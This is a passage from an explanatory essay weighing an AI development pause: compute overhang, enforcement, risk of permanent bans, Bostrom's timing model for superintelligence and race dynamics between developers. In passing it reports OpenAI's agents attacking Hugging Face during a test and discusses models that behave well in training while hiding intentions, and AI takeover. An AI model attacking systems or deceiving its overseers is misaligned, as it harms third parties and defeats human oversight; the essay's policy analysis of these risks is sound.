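The last column uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024), which Carlsmith cites, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Over two years it would halve three times, falling by a factor of 8. If researchers kept finding better methods during a pause but could not use them to train a stronger model, that gain would also build up. The gain would probably be smaller than this, because a pause would also stop many of the large experiments used to test new methods.

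A regulator can also lift the limit in steps. In the case shown in the first row of the table, it could allow a fivefold increase when the pause ends, another after six months and a third after a year. The limit would then be 125 times its old level. Available compute would have grown from 25 to 125 times that level over the same year, so the overhang would be gone without any step larger than fivefold.

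Belrose objects that even a gradual release makes progress faster than it would be without a pause. She is right in this example, because developers get a fivefold increase every six months, when each would normally take them a year. If the regulator allowed only one such increase a year, the backlog would never clear. She also doubts that politicians would keep to a careful schedule once countries outside the pause began to catch up.

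Her argument assumes that progress without a pause is gradual. She had some grounds for this in 2023, because returns to additional compute diminish and new research had found that abilities which seemed to appear suddenly in language models had grown steadily. But AI companies have since begun to automate their own research. According to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, nobody can rule out that this will bring weekly or even daily jumps as large as the one in cybersecurity skills that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If so, continuing could produce many sudden jumps, while a pause would produce one when it ended. A pause just before full automation might therefore prevent more discontinuity than it caused.

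### Safety research without new models

Belrose also expects a pause to harm alignment research, which it is supposed to help. She argued that researchers limited to models no stronger than GPT-4 would learn little, because developers could already align GPT-4 quite well. As evidence, she points to the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on and mostly worked on theory. She thinks this work achieved very little, and notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has admitted that its efforts failed. She expects a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas become orthodoxy because nobody can test them.

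The comparison is weaker than it looks, because researchers in 2019 had no capable language models, while researchers in a pause would keep every existing model. They would also have more to work on than in 2023. For example, they could investigate why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which doesn't require a stronger model. Her objection is stronger for longer pauses, because researchers would learn less and less from the same models, and some faults may appear only in more capable ones.

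Carlsmith wants a pause to leave room for safety research. He thinks a plan that only stops progress ("red-lighting") is incomplete without a way to approve the next step ("green-lighting"). It should also let researchers experiment on real AI systems and let AI models do much of the research, since human specialists are few and slow. The rules would have to give researchers access to capable models and enough compute to run them. Belrose predicts that officials would insist on vetting each safety project in case it also made AI more capable, which would slow the research substantially. Her worry is reasonable, because work on safety is hard to separate from work on capabilities. Training on human feedback, for example, made language models both less harmful and more useful.

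Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use the time to enhance human intelligence first, because they think present-day humans are not clever enough to solve alignment. A pause designed around this plan would have to be very long. Carlsmith expects any biological method to take more than a decade, since someone has to develop it, the enhanced people have to grow up or recover, and they then have to do the research. Copying a human brain into a computer might be quicker with help from AI, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

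The weight these side effects deserve depends on how hard alignment is. Belrose is optimistic, partly because developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. She also argues that training would almost surely weaken a secret plan to kill people, because the plan does nothing to improve the model's score. A commenter on her essay answered that a model might learn to behave well in training and still betray people elsewhere, and that researchers could not reliably tell the difference. If Belrose is right, a pause has little to offer and even modest side effects count against it, but if the commenter is right, a pause could be worth having despite several of them.

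### Less careful developers and rival states

Belrose assumes that a realistic pause would cover some Western countries and leave out much of the rest of the world, and argues that it would stop careful developers while others continued. The researchers who care least about safety would take remote jobs with foreign companies. Others would set up illegal laboratories at home and rent computers abroad. Companies that obeyed the letter of the law would look for loopholes, such as building a model with too few parameters (its adjustable numbers) to meet the legal definition but using them more efficiently. Governments outside the pause would invest heavily while they had the chance to get ahead.

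Carlsmith is more confident about enforcement within a country. Governments already forbid some research on chemical and biological weapons, and he thinks a serious effort to enforce a law usually deters most people. He is less sure about hidden projects abroad. At the same eight-month halving time, a developer with 10 per cent of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1 per cent in about four and a half. But the halving time could be anywhere from five to fourteen months, so the developer with 10 per cent might need less than a year and a half or almost four years. The calculation also assumes that the hidden developer has the best methods and that a pause doesn't slow research. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for a few years, but probably not for decades.

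A critic of Belrose's essay defended a national pause as a temporary measure until governments agreed on international rules. Belrose replied that nobody can assume those rules will follow, and asked whether a national pause would be worse than no pause if they never came.

Whether a pause by one country would increase the danger depends largely on the size of that country's lead. Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a leader slows down only for as long as it can without falling behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China by about six months. If so, a two-year American pause would leave China about eighteen months ahead, unless Chinese progress slowed too, as Kokotajlo expects.

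Carlsmith thinks that people worried about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. He considers the risk of permanent authoritarian rule too serious to ignore, even next to the risk of extinction. An agreement that froze every country where it stood would avoid the problem at first, but the problem would return when someone wanted permission to resume development.

Within one country, a company could send a regulator a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its next system will be safe. The regulator would keep the company's secrets from its competitors. Rival states have no such neutral regulator. If the United States showed its methods to an international body with Chinese staff, it would expect Beijing, and any secret project there, to get them at once. It would then lose its advantage in algorithms as well as time. But if it withheld the methods, the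 inspectors might not be able to judge whether the system was safe. Carlsmith considers this one of the main obstacles to a cooperative agreement and offers only tentative solutions, such as using AI to check a safety case without revealing its contents.

### Enforcement and the concentration of power

The rivals could avoid the quarrel over secrets by building advanced AI together in a single project, or one country could become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Either outcome would concentrate power, the harm that worries Carlsmith most. An aviation regulator can certify aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers stay in business. But at the international level, the people who decide when AI development may continue could also control the only advanced AI.

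Belrose thinks that a global government able to enforce a moratorium would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. She refers readers to Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, written for the same debate in 2023, for the details. Barnett says the danger depends on how long the pause lasts. Because training keeps getting cheaper, he doubts that anything short of a global police state could sustain a ban for more than a few decades.

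This objection is much weaker against a pause of two or three years, during which inspectors could concentrate on large data centres and chip factories. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction. He finds the machinery for monitoring chips somewhat frightening, but thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms would be far worse.

Unrestrained development can also concentrate power in whichever company or government gets ahead. A pause could give legislatures and courts time to strengthen their controls before that happens. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, giving their powers an expiry date and making them work in public. He doesn't claim to know whether the net effect would be good, and he warns people whose main concern is alignment not to assume that restraint helps with every other risk.

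### A pause that never ends

Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed date for lifting the restrictions. A government might pass an outright ban, keep extending a temporary one, or set conditions too strict for anyone to meet.

He cites Germany as an example of the second route. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government ordered its oldest nuclear reactors to shut for three months. They never restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. But Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and had only recently extended the reactors' operating lives, so the moratorium mostly revived an old policy.

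Nuclear testing is a less convincing example of a pause that never ends. Barnett counts it among the moratoriums that became bans, because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 and a 1963 treaty prohibited tests above ground. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and within two months had exploded the most powerful bomb in history, so the episode better illustrates a burst of activity after a pause.

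Barnett's third route is the most plausible for AI. If a law requires proof that a system is safe, and researchers can't rule out that the system is hiding its intentions, the pause could last for decades without anyone choosing that. Carlsmith also warns against requiring a formal proof or near-universal agreement among experts. During a pause, engineered pandemics and nuclear war could still destroy civilisation, and safe superintelligence might help prevent them. Carlsmith assumes, for the sake of argument, that the risk of such a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year. On that assumption, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points.

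Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and halves with every year of safety work, but each year of a pause also adds some danger. The first year removes 10 percentage points of risk, the second 5 and the seventh about 0.16. The eighth would remove only 0.08, less than the danger it added, so the pause should end after seven years with a small risk remaining. A rule that required proof of safety would prolong the pause. If the risk fell more slowly, the best length could be longer or shorter. A starting risk of 20 per cent would not justify any pause if it fell by only 0.05 points a year. The calculation also leaves out people who die of ordinary causes during the delay, and counting them would shorten the pause.

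A pause may well not last forever. Carlsmith thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he expects that some developer would eventually get round the restrictions. The money and military power that make a pause hard to start would also create constant pressure to end it. Belrose opposes a global pause because it would probably fail and would be dangerous if it succeeded. Those claims are consistent, but the two dangers can't both be likely, so the more confident someone is that developers will evade a pause, the less they should fear a permanent one.

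### An AI winter

Some opponents of a pause fear that it would permanently drive away investment. Investors pay for data centres largely because they expect better models. If a law delayed those models for an unknown period, companies with large debts might fail and their engineers might find other work.

AI has been through two long funding slumps, known as AI winters. One began in the 1970s, after James Lighthill wrote a damning report for a British research council and American defence agencies cut their support. Another began in the late 1980s, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. Funding recovered both times, but only after years. Both slumps followed disappointment with what the technology could do, whereas companies in a pause could go on selling models that customers already use. A permanent loss of investment therefore seems unlikely, but a two-year pause might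 well delay progress by more than two years.

That would be a serious loss for anyone counting on AI to cure diseases. It would make AI itself more dangerous only in some circumstances, for example if AI companies stopped paying for safety research, or if states that don't need private investors kept developing AI.

An AI winter would also shrink the overhang. The 25-fold jump requires companies to keep buying chips at full speed for two years, and in a winter they would stop. Companies are more likely to slow their buying than to continue at full speed or stop, because they would still need chips to serve customers with their existing models. They could later use many of the same chips for training.

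### What a better design can fix

Any pause would have some drawbacks. Researchers would have to wait to learn whatever they can learn only by studying a stronger model, and everyone would remain exposed to other dangers for longer. Hardware and algorithms would probably improve at least a little during the pause, so there would also be some overhang.

The other harms depend on who takes part, what the rules cover and how the pause ends, but a remedy for one can make another worse. Including every major country keeps work from moving abroad, but it requires the strong international enforcement that Belrose and Barnett fear. Lifting the limit in steps reduces the overhang, but rival governments have to approve each step, which brings back the problem of secrets. Generous access for safety researchers may lead to better algorithms, and a hidden developer who obtained them would catch up sooner.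 An expiry date protects against permanent controls, but it lets every company plan to have its chips ready by then, even if nobody has solved the safety problem.

These conflicts are mildest in a pause that lasts a few years and restricts only the largest concentrations of compute, and they get worse the longer the pause lasts. Carlsmith would prefer a series of checkpoints to one long stop. The restraints would stay in force at each new level of capability, and there would be a realistic way to earn approval for the next. He also rejects the advice to give up technical alignment research and campaign only for a ban, because researchers may need to have made progress by the time the restraints fail.

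Belrose's objections are strongest against the pause she expected governments to adopt, which would cover only part of the world, leave out hardware and end abruptly. She thought anything better was politically unrealistic. Carlsmith answers that political will could change drastically once AI begins to transform people's lives, but he concedes that a badly executed attempt at a pause could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

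## What do people alive now lose by waiting?

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, mostly of disease and old age. If superintelligence could cure those conditions, even a well-designed pause of one year would deprive tens of millions of people of the chance of a much longer life, and no regulator could prevent that loss. Anyone who gives this loss enough weight can accept a high risk from AI and still oppose a halt, even one that every government would honour.

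In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk that reasoning would justify. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient might die during surgery, but without it the disease will probably kill them within months, and if it succeeds they gain many years of better health. They could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics often use, because a person who refuses to play roulette stays safe.

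He takes a person-affecting view, which leaves out people who might exist in the future. On this view, a catastrophe that killed everyone would take from each person only the years they had left, which at present means a few decades. An impersonal view includes possible future people, so it treats extinction as a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive.

### Now or never

Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence people have 40 more years to live on average, which he gets by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent of people would die each year. At that rate, an average life would last roughly 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years.

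Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence now kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1400, or about 97 per cent.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (here 1/40) and *m*₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1400). Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. If the chance of dying never changes, life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance, so a life is worth *q*₀/*m*₀ without superintelligence and *q*₁/*m*₁ with it. Launching is better if (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ exceeds *q*₀/*m*₀, or

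*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. It would rise to 67 per cent if all 60 years were also twice as good.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that every year counts equally. Many people care less about a year in the distant future than about next year, so his middle setting discounts later years by 3 per cent annually. This makes 1,400 years worth about 33 present ones, and 40 years worth about 18. He also adds a standard measure of risk aversion from health economics, because few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately.

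| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 40 years without superintelligence, 1,400 with it | 97% |
| 40 years without it, 60 with it | 33% |
| 40 and 1,400 years, with a 3% discount | 44% |
| The same, and life after the launch is twice as good | 72% |
| The same, and people are averse to risk | 61% |

The first two limits are Bostrom's own, and the other three follow from his formulas. If people gained only 20 years, with a 3 per cent discount and no improvement in quality of life, the limit would fall to 15 per cent. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on its assumptions, but most of these limits are far higher than the 1-in-10 chance that some people consider obviously unacceptable.

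### How long to wait

The patient can also postpone the operation, and safety research may reduce the risk in the meantime. Suppose the risk at launch starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed percentage each year. Each extra year of waiting makes the launch safer, but about 2.5 per cent of people die during it, including some whom a successful launch would have saved. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to

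*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *r* is the rate of safety progress, expressed as a continuous rate. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, *r* is about 0.105 and *p*\* is about 19 per cent. A world that starts at 50 per cent should wait 9.4 years to get there. One that starts at 20 per cent should wait eight months, and one that starts at 5 per cent shouldn't wait at all.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many such combinations, including these:

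| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

(This table has 31 years where the paper prints 14.3, because the paper's own formula gives 31.) Waits are longest when the risk is high and safety progress is slow. If progress is fast, the work is soon done, and if there is hardly any, waiting achieves little.

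In the previous section's example, the risk started at 20 per cent and halved every year. The best pause was seven years if the only danger of delay was a small yearly chance of some other catastrophe. Counting ordinary deaths shortens it to 2.6 years, which is still substantial. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and if he is right, Bostrom's model supports slowing down.

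The other refinements push in different directions:

- **Discounting** lengthens the wait. At 3 per cent a year, the eight-month delay in the table becomes 2.6 years. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the advice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years.
- **A better life after the launch** shortens it. If that life is twice as good, the 2.6 years fall to zero. The effect has a ceiling, though. With a 3 per cent discount and 10 per cent yearly progress, no improvement in the quality of life, however large, justifies an immediate launch at a risk above 34 per cent. If the improvement is large enough, discounting itself starts to favour speed, because impatient people want the better life sooner.
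- **Risk aversion** lengthens the wait again, to 1.1 years in the same case.

With all three included, a world that starts with a 50 per cent chance that launching AGI would kill everyone, and cuts that risk by a tenth each year, should wait 8.4 years. The risk at launch would then be 21 per cent.

These figures are averages for the whole population, and the best date differs greatly between people. Under the simple formula used earlier, with a risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, someone with eight years to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with sixty should want to wait almost thirteen years. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore choose an earlier date.

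He rejects the view that a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years, which would favour a later date. This is partly because old people don't seem to agree. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. He also argues that later years seem less valuable now mainly because they so often bring illness and loneliness, and that superintelligence might cure the illness.

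### Fast to AGI, then a short pause

So far the model assumes that AGI is ready to launch and that safety research advances at a constant rate. Bostrom's more elaborate version separates the years before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between its completion and full deployment. He expects safety research to speed up at the start of that pause, because researchers could study the real system and use it in their work, and then to slow once they have solved the easiest problems.

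In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent for the following year. After that it falls by 10 per cent a year for five years and by 2 per cent a year from then on. If the starting risk is 50 per cent, it is about 30 per cent when AGI arrives, 21 per cent after four months and 15 per cent a year later. Under the model, it is best to launch at that point, after a pause of 1.3 years. If the starting risk is 20 per cent, the best pause is under four months.

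Reaching AGI sooner is also better in the model, because the period of rapid safety progress then begins earlier. Bostrom sums up this approach of reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the decision-maker in this scenario could have AGI immediately, the best plan at a starting risk of 50 per cent would be to take it, pause for about four years, and launch eleven months before the original AGI date.

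In practice nobody will know the exact risk, so he adds safety tests. Each system is equally likely to start at any of seven risk levels from 1 to 99 per cent, and it fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In a scenario where AGI already exists, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because systems that keep passing can launch early. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

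The advice to hurry depends on the burst of safety progress, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no measurements. It also depends on his model's assumption that the AI itself can cause a catastrophe only at launch, but OpenAI's agents were still taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous as AGI approaches, with twice the ordinary death rate, and concludes that the pause should be shorter. But if an unreleased AGI is itself dangerous, that is also a reason not to hurry towards it.

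In practice, the recommended pause may also be longer than any company's lead. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because that requires no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that leads are currently a few months at most, and many of his scenarios call for a pause of more than a year. Competition already makes companies hurry, so his advice would change their behaviour mainly at the final stage, when they would find it hardest to stop.

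A longer pause would need governments, and Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Overhang and a failure to restart are among them. Others include:

- A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters.
- An exemption for national security may move the work into military laboratories, with less public oversight.
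- If campaigners warn of disaster and none happens, people may ignore later warnings.
- AI companies that feel threatened may join forces to play down the risk and sideline their own safety researchers.

Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it results from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for technical reasons. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level as they neared a dangerous system, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirmed that their biggest data centres were idle. He doesn't advocate any of these policies in the paper, and says that his analysis does not by itself support a particular one.

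### The 1,400 years and other ways to live longer

Readers of the paper have called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary. Raising it barely changes the timing, because superintelligence is already worth so much in the model that what matters most is living long enough to benefit. In the simple formula, with a starting risk of 50 per cent and 10 per cent yearly progress, replacing 1,400 years with a million shortens the wait from 9.4 years to 9.1. Lowering the figure matters much more, since the wait would be 14 years if a successful launch gave people only 100 years, and almost 20 if it gave them 60. So the case for speed depends on the claim that superintelligence would defeat ageing as well as cure some diseases.

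The recommended wait also depends on how long people would live without superintelligence. If ordinary medical progress raised the average from 40 remaining years to 100, the same formula would give a wait of 17 years instead of 9.4. At a starting risk of 20 per cent, the wait would grow from eight months to almost nine years. Bostrom accepts this reasoning and says that waiting fifty years might make sense if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, because fewer people would die in those fifty years than now die in ten.

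Bostrom tests such a fall in mortality as a variation on his main model but never estimates how likely it is. Critics object that this makes superintelligence look like the only treatment available. He thinks AI short of AGI is unlikely to cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. Yet his model assumes that a successful superintelligence cuts mortality at once, which seems inconsistent. This hardly affects his results, since a ten-year delay before the treatments arrived would reduce the 1,400 years to about 1,100 and the 97 per cent limit to 96.

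The assumption that everyone benefits matters more. If only half the population received the treatments, the average gain would still be very large, but the other half would have risked their lives for nothing. Bostrom leaves who benefits outside the paper's scope.

He also counts a failed launch as death, although catastrophic risk includes futures in which people survive under a permanent tyranny or a hostile AI. If failure instead meant a long life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the limit in the simplest model would fall from 97 to 49 per cent.

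### Future generations

Bostrom says that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out the impersonal view, which he set aside for later work. It also omits what he calls arcane considerations, including the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that the world is a simulation. In the version he posted for discussion, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that any overall judgement would have to include other important factors.

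The impersonal view would give a very different answer, as his own earlier work shows. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that a civilisation spread across the galaxies could last for billions of years and contain an immense number of people. If it lasted a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of its future, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about that length. Any delay that a government could realistically impose would be far shorter.

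The two papers don't contradict each other, because they start from different premises. Bostrom noticed the tension long before 2026. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on his 2014 book, records his point that the person-affecting view favours speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die within the century.

Many people probably hold neither view purely. One reader of the paper recalculated the model for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, this modest concern for the future lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to almost 20 and cuts the risk at launch from 19 to 6 per cent.

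The same reader also compared two launches. The first carries a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies. The second is certain to kill 20 per cent of people, and the rest get their long lives. Bostrom's simplest models value the two equally because each person faces the same odds in both. Most people would regard the second launch as mass murder, but the first is worse for anyone who wants humanity to continue, because the survivors of the second could have descendants.

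In reply to readers, Bostrom said he would not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it might be part of a more plausible one. He also argued that the person-affecting view describes governments better than the impersonal view does, since they spend far more on their living citizens than on distant generations. Critics cited climate policy and nuclear waste storage as evidence that governments care about people not yet born. These points are compatible, because a government may care much more about the living and still consider human extinction worse than eight billion individual deaths.

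### Does the case for delay favour one species?

Matthew Barnett, who warned that a pause might never end, also challenges the impersonal case for delay. He says its proponents usually argue that extinction would destroy nearly all future value, so even a tiny reduction in its probability matters more than getting the benefits of AI sooner. They add that delay reduces that probability by giving safety researchers more time.

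Barnett accepts that an asteroid that wiped out humanity could destroy most future value, because it could leave no civilisation behind. But AI systems that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own. A utilitarian wants as much well-being as possible, whoever has it, and would have no reason to think that most future value had been lost if the AI systems' experiences mattered as much as human ones. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species.

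He agrees that extinction would be terrible for people alive at the time, but he thinks their interests favour faster development unless the risk is high. He considers delay rational for someone who puts the chance of extinction above about 50 per cent, and thinks faster development is the more sensible personal choice for someone who puts it below about 15 per cent.

Barnett's thresholds are rough judgements, but they can be compared with Bostrom's simplest timing model. In that model, waiting is worthwhile at a risk of 15 per cent only if safety work reduces the risk by more than about 13 per cent a year. At 50 per cent, a reduction of about 2.3 per cent a year is enough. So someone who thinks the risk is low could still favour delay if they expected safety research to make fast progress, and Barnett's thresholds don't take that expectation into account.

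Barnett concedes that a utilitarian could argue for delay on other grounds, namely that AI systems might not be conscious, might cause great suffering, or might pursue goals with little value. But he complains that advocates of delay rarely make these arguments. One critic answered that Barnett had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. Barnett replied that it could just as easily be more valuable, and that nobody knows enough to assume either.

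That uncertainty still seems to favour keeping humans in charge for now. People who survive can study whether machines are conscious and hand power to the machines later, whereas a takeover would be very hard to undo. Someone who openly values humanity's survival for its own sake has also made no error. Barnett has shown only that this person, like most people, isn't a pure utilitarian.

### Consent

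In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, although in medicine the patient decides whether to have the operation. He grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence.

Bostrom's argument suggests the reply that nobody consented to ageing either, and that a majority that chose to wait would impose the delay on people who are about to die. But most moral codes judge it worse to kill people than to fail to save them, and a failed launch would kill people who had refused the gamble. A vote would also provide information about how much risk people would accept, an input that the model currently takes from a formula.

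Häggström doubts that the formula describes what people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a thousand-year life. Häggström, who is 58, also cares about future generations, whom the formula excludes. Bostrom does discuss concern for other people, but only for those already alive. He expects that grandparents' wish to wait for their grandchildren's sake would roughly cancel out younger people's wish to hurry for their parents' sake.

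Some of Häggström's examples make the paper sound more reckless than it is. He points out that it sometimes recommends launching immediately at a 95 per cent risk of doom. This result comes from the simple timing model when safety research makes no progress, so waiting can't help. Under the same model, with 10 per cent progress a year, the best choice is to wait more than fifteen years, and with no progress but a 3 per cent discount, it is never to launch.

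Häggström's complaint about presentation is harder to dismiss. Bostrom can answer any critic by saying that he only worked out what one ethical view implies, but he presents the surgery comparison as the right way to think about superintelligence, and readers may remember it without the premise that only existing people count. Häggström also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first.

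Häggström had a similar worry about Bostrom's earlier work, which supported the opposite conclusion. In 2013 Bostrom had calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. In a 2016 book Häggström wrote that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking that reasoning literally. He now fears that policymakers will act on the new paper, and that it will encourage Amodei, who already wants to press ahead. He believes Amodei is clever enough to see the flaws in Bostrom's reasoning but has strong motives to overlook them, more for glory and ambition than for money.

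## Is it safer if careful developers or democracies lead?

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Its founders have defended the company ever since by arguing that if powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, some of the people building it should be people who take the danger seriously. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) adds that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need such models to work on. A company at the frontier can also set an example for competitors and get governments to listen to it.

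Aschenbrenner makes a similar case for the United States taking the lead, and Amodei for a coalition of democracies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that anyone can safely get far ahead.

### A careful company in front

A company can justify a great deal by its need to stay ahead. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin pressed Amodei on this in the autumn of 2026. Calvin's examples included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy use of compute to speed up AI research, and a comment he attributed to Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that Anthropic had delayed its Mythos model, filtered requests about biology very aggressively, supported export controls and refused to sell to companies based in China.

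Both lists can be accurate, since a company that believes being ahead helps it improve safety also has to do what is needed to stay ahead. Zvi accepts that Anthropic's choices involved large sacrifices. He thinks its approach could work if the problem mainly calls for competence and care, but that the outlook is grim if the problem is much harder.

### A lead for the democracies

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake in the race to AGI. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and he expects the American government to take charge of the work before it is built. He wants a lead partly for safety, because a country two years ahead could spend some months on alignment at the critical moment, which a two-month lead wouldn't allow.

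In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an alliance of democracies that would secure the supply of advanced chips, deny them to adversaries, and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June 2026 restatement, compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. Under this proposal, members would remain sovereign but share chips and chip-making equipment, defend one another with AI-driven cyberdefences and drones, and renounce AI-powered repression at home. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit others that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. If some regimes stayed out, the members would be well placed to "contain and outcompete" them.

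The idea was circulating before either man published. The Strategist's *How to win the artificial general intelligence race and not end humanity*, from late 2023, urged democracies to keep as large a lead as possible and to give regulators the power to shut down exceptionally risky projects. It assumed they had 10 to 40 years to prepare. Amodei now thinks one or two more years of current trends would probably produce powerful AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the American lead over China to gain time to manage the risks and to strengthen the American negotiating position.

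Most of this reasoning treats a lead as time the leader can spend on safety. The amount of time depends on the competition.

### How a race uses up the time for safety

Suppose that without any safety work, company A could build AGI in 40 weeks and company B in 47, and that making AGI safe takes another 52 weeks. A can spend seven weeks on safety and still finish no later than B. If A spends twenty weeks, it finishes in week 60. B can then do twelve weeks of safety work, finish in week 59 and win. Unless B chooses to hold back, A can therefore spend no more than its seven-week lead on safety.

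In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out when B would hold back. In their model, each team has a level of skill and chooses what share of the necessary safety work to do. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the share of safety work the winner did. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team is equally happy with a safe win by a rival, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

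Let Δ be A's lead as a share of the safety work, here 7/52, or about 13 per cent. If A does a share *s*, B can overtake by doing slightly less than *s* − Δ, and B's expected score is then about *s* − Δ. If B lets A win, it scores (1 − *e*)*s*. B overtakes if *s* − Δ is larger, so the most safety work A can do and still win is

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

At full enmity, A can do only seven weeks of safety work, and the chance of disaster is 87 per cent. If B minds A's victory half as much, A can do fourteen weeks and the chance falls to 73 per cent. If enmity (*e*) is about 0.13 or less, A can do the full year of safety work. In the model, a team that skips all safety work is certain to cause a disaster, so these figures are not forecasts.

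The formula doesn't include A's character. Every team in the model fears disaster and does as much safety work as it can, whereas the argument for a careful leader assumes that some teams would waste their lead. If they would, a careful leader is better than a reckless one, but in this example the advantage against a hostile rival is worth only seven weeks of work. The formula also suggests a danger in insisting that everything depends on who wins. A government that comes to see a rival's victory as no better than extinction has an *e* close to 1, and will skip more safety work if it is slightly behind.

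Extra teams make matters worse, and so does better information. Let skill vary evenly between 0 and μ, where 1 is the speed a team gains by skipping all safety work. If *n* teams know nobody's skill, not even their own, each does a share μ/(*ne*) of the safety work, up to all of it. If everyone knows everything, the leader is back to Δ/*e*, and the average gap between first and second is μ/(*n* + 1), which shrinks with every new team. At full enmity, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

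| Teams | μ = 1, nobody knows any team's skill | μ = 1, everyone knows | μ = 4, nobody knows | μ = 4, everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 23% |
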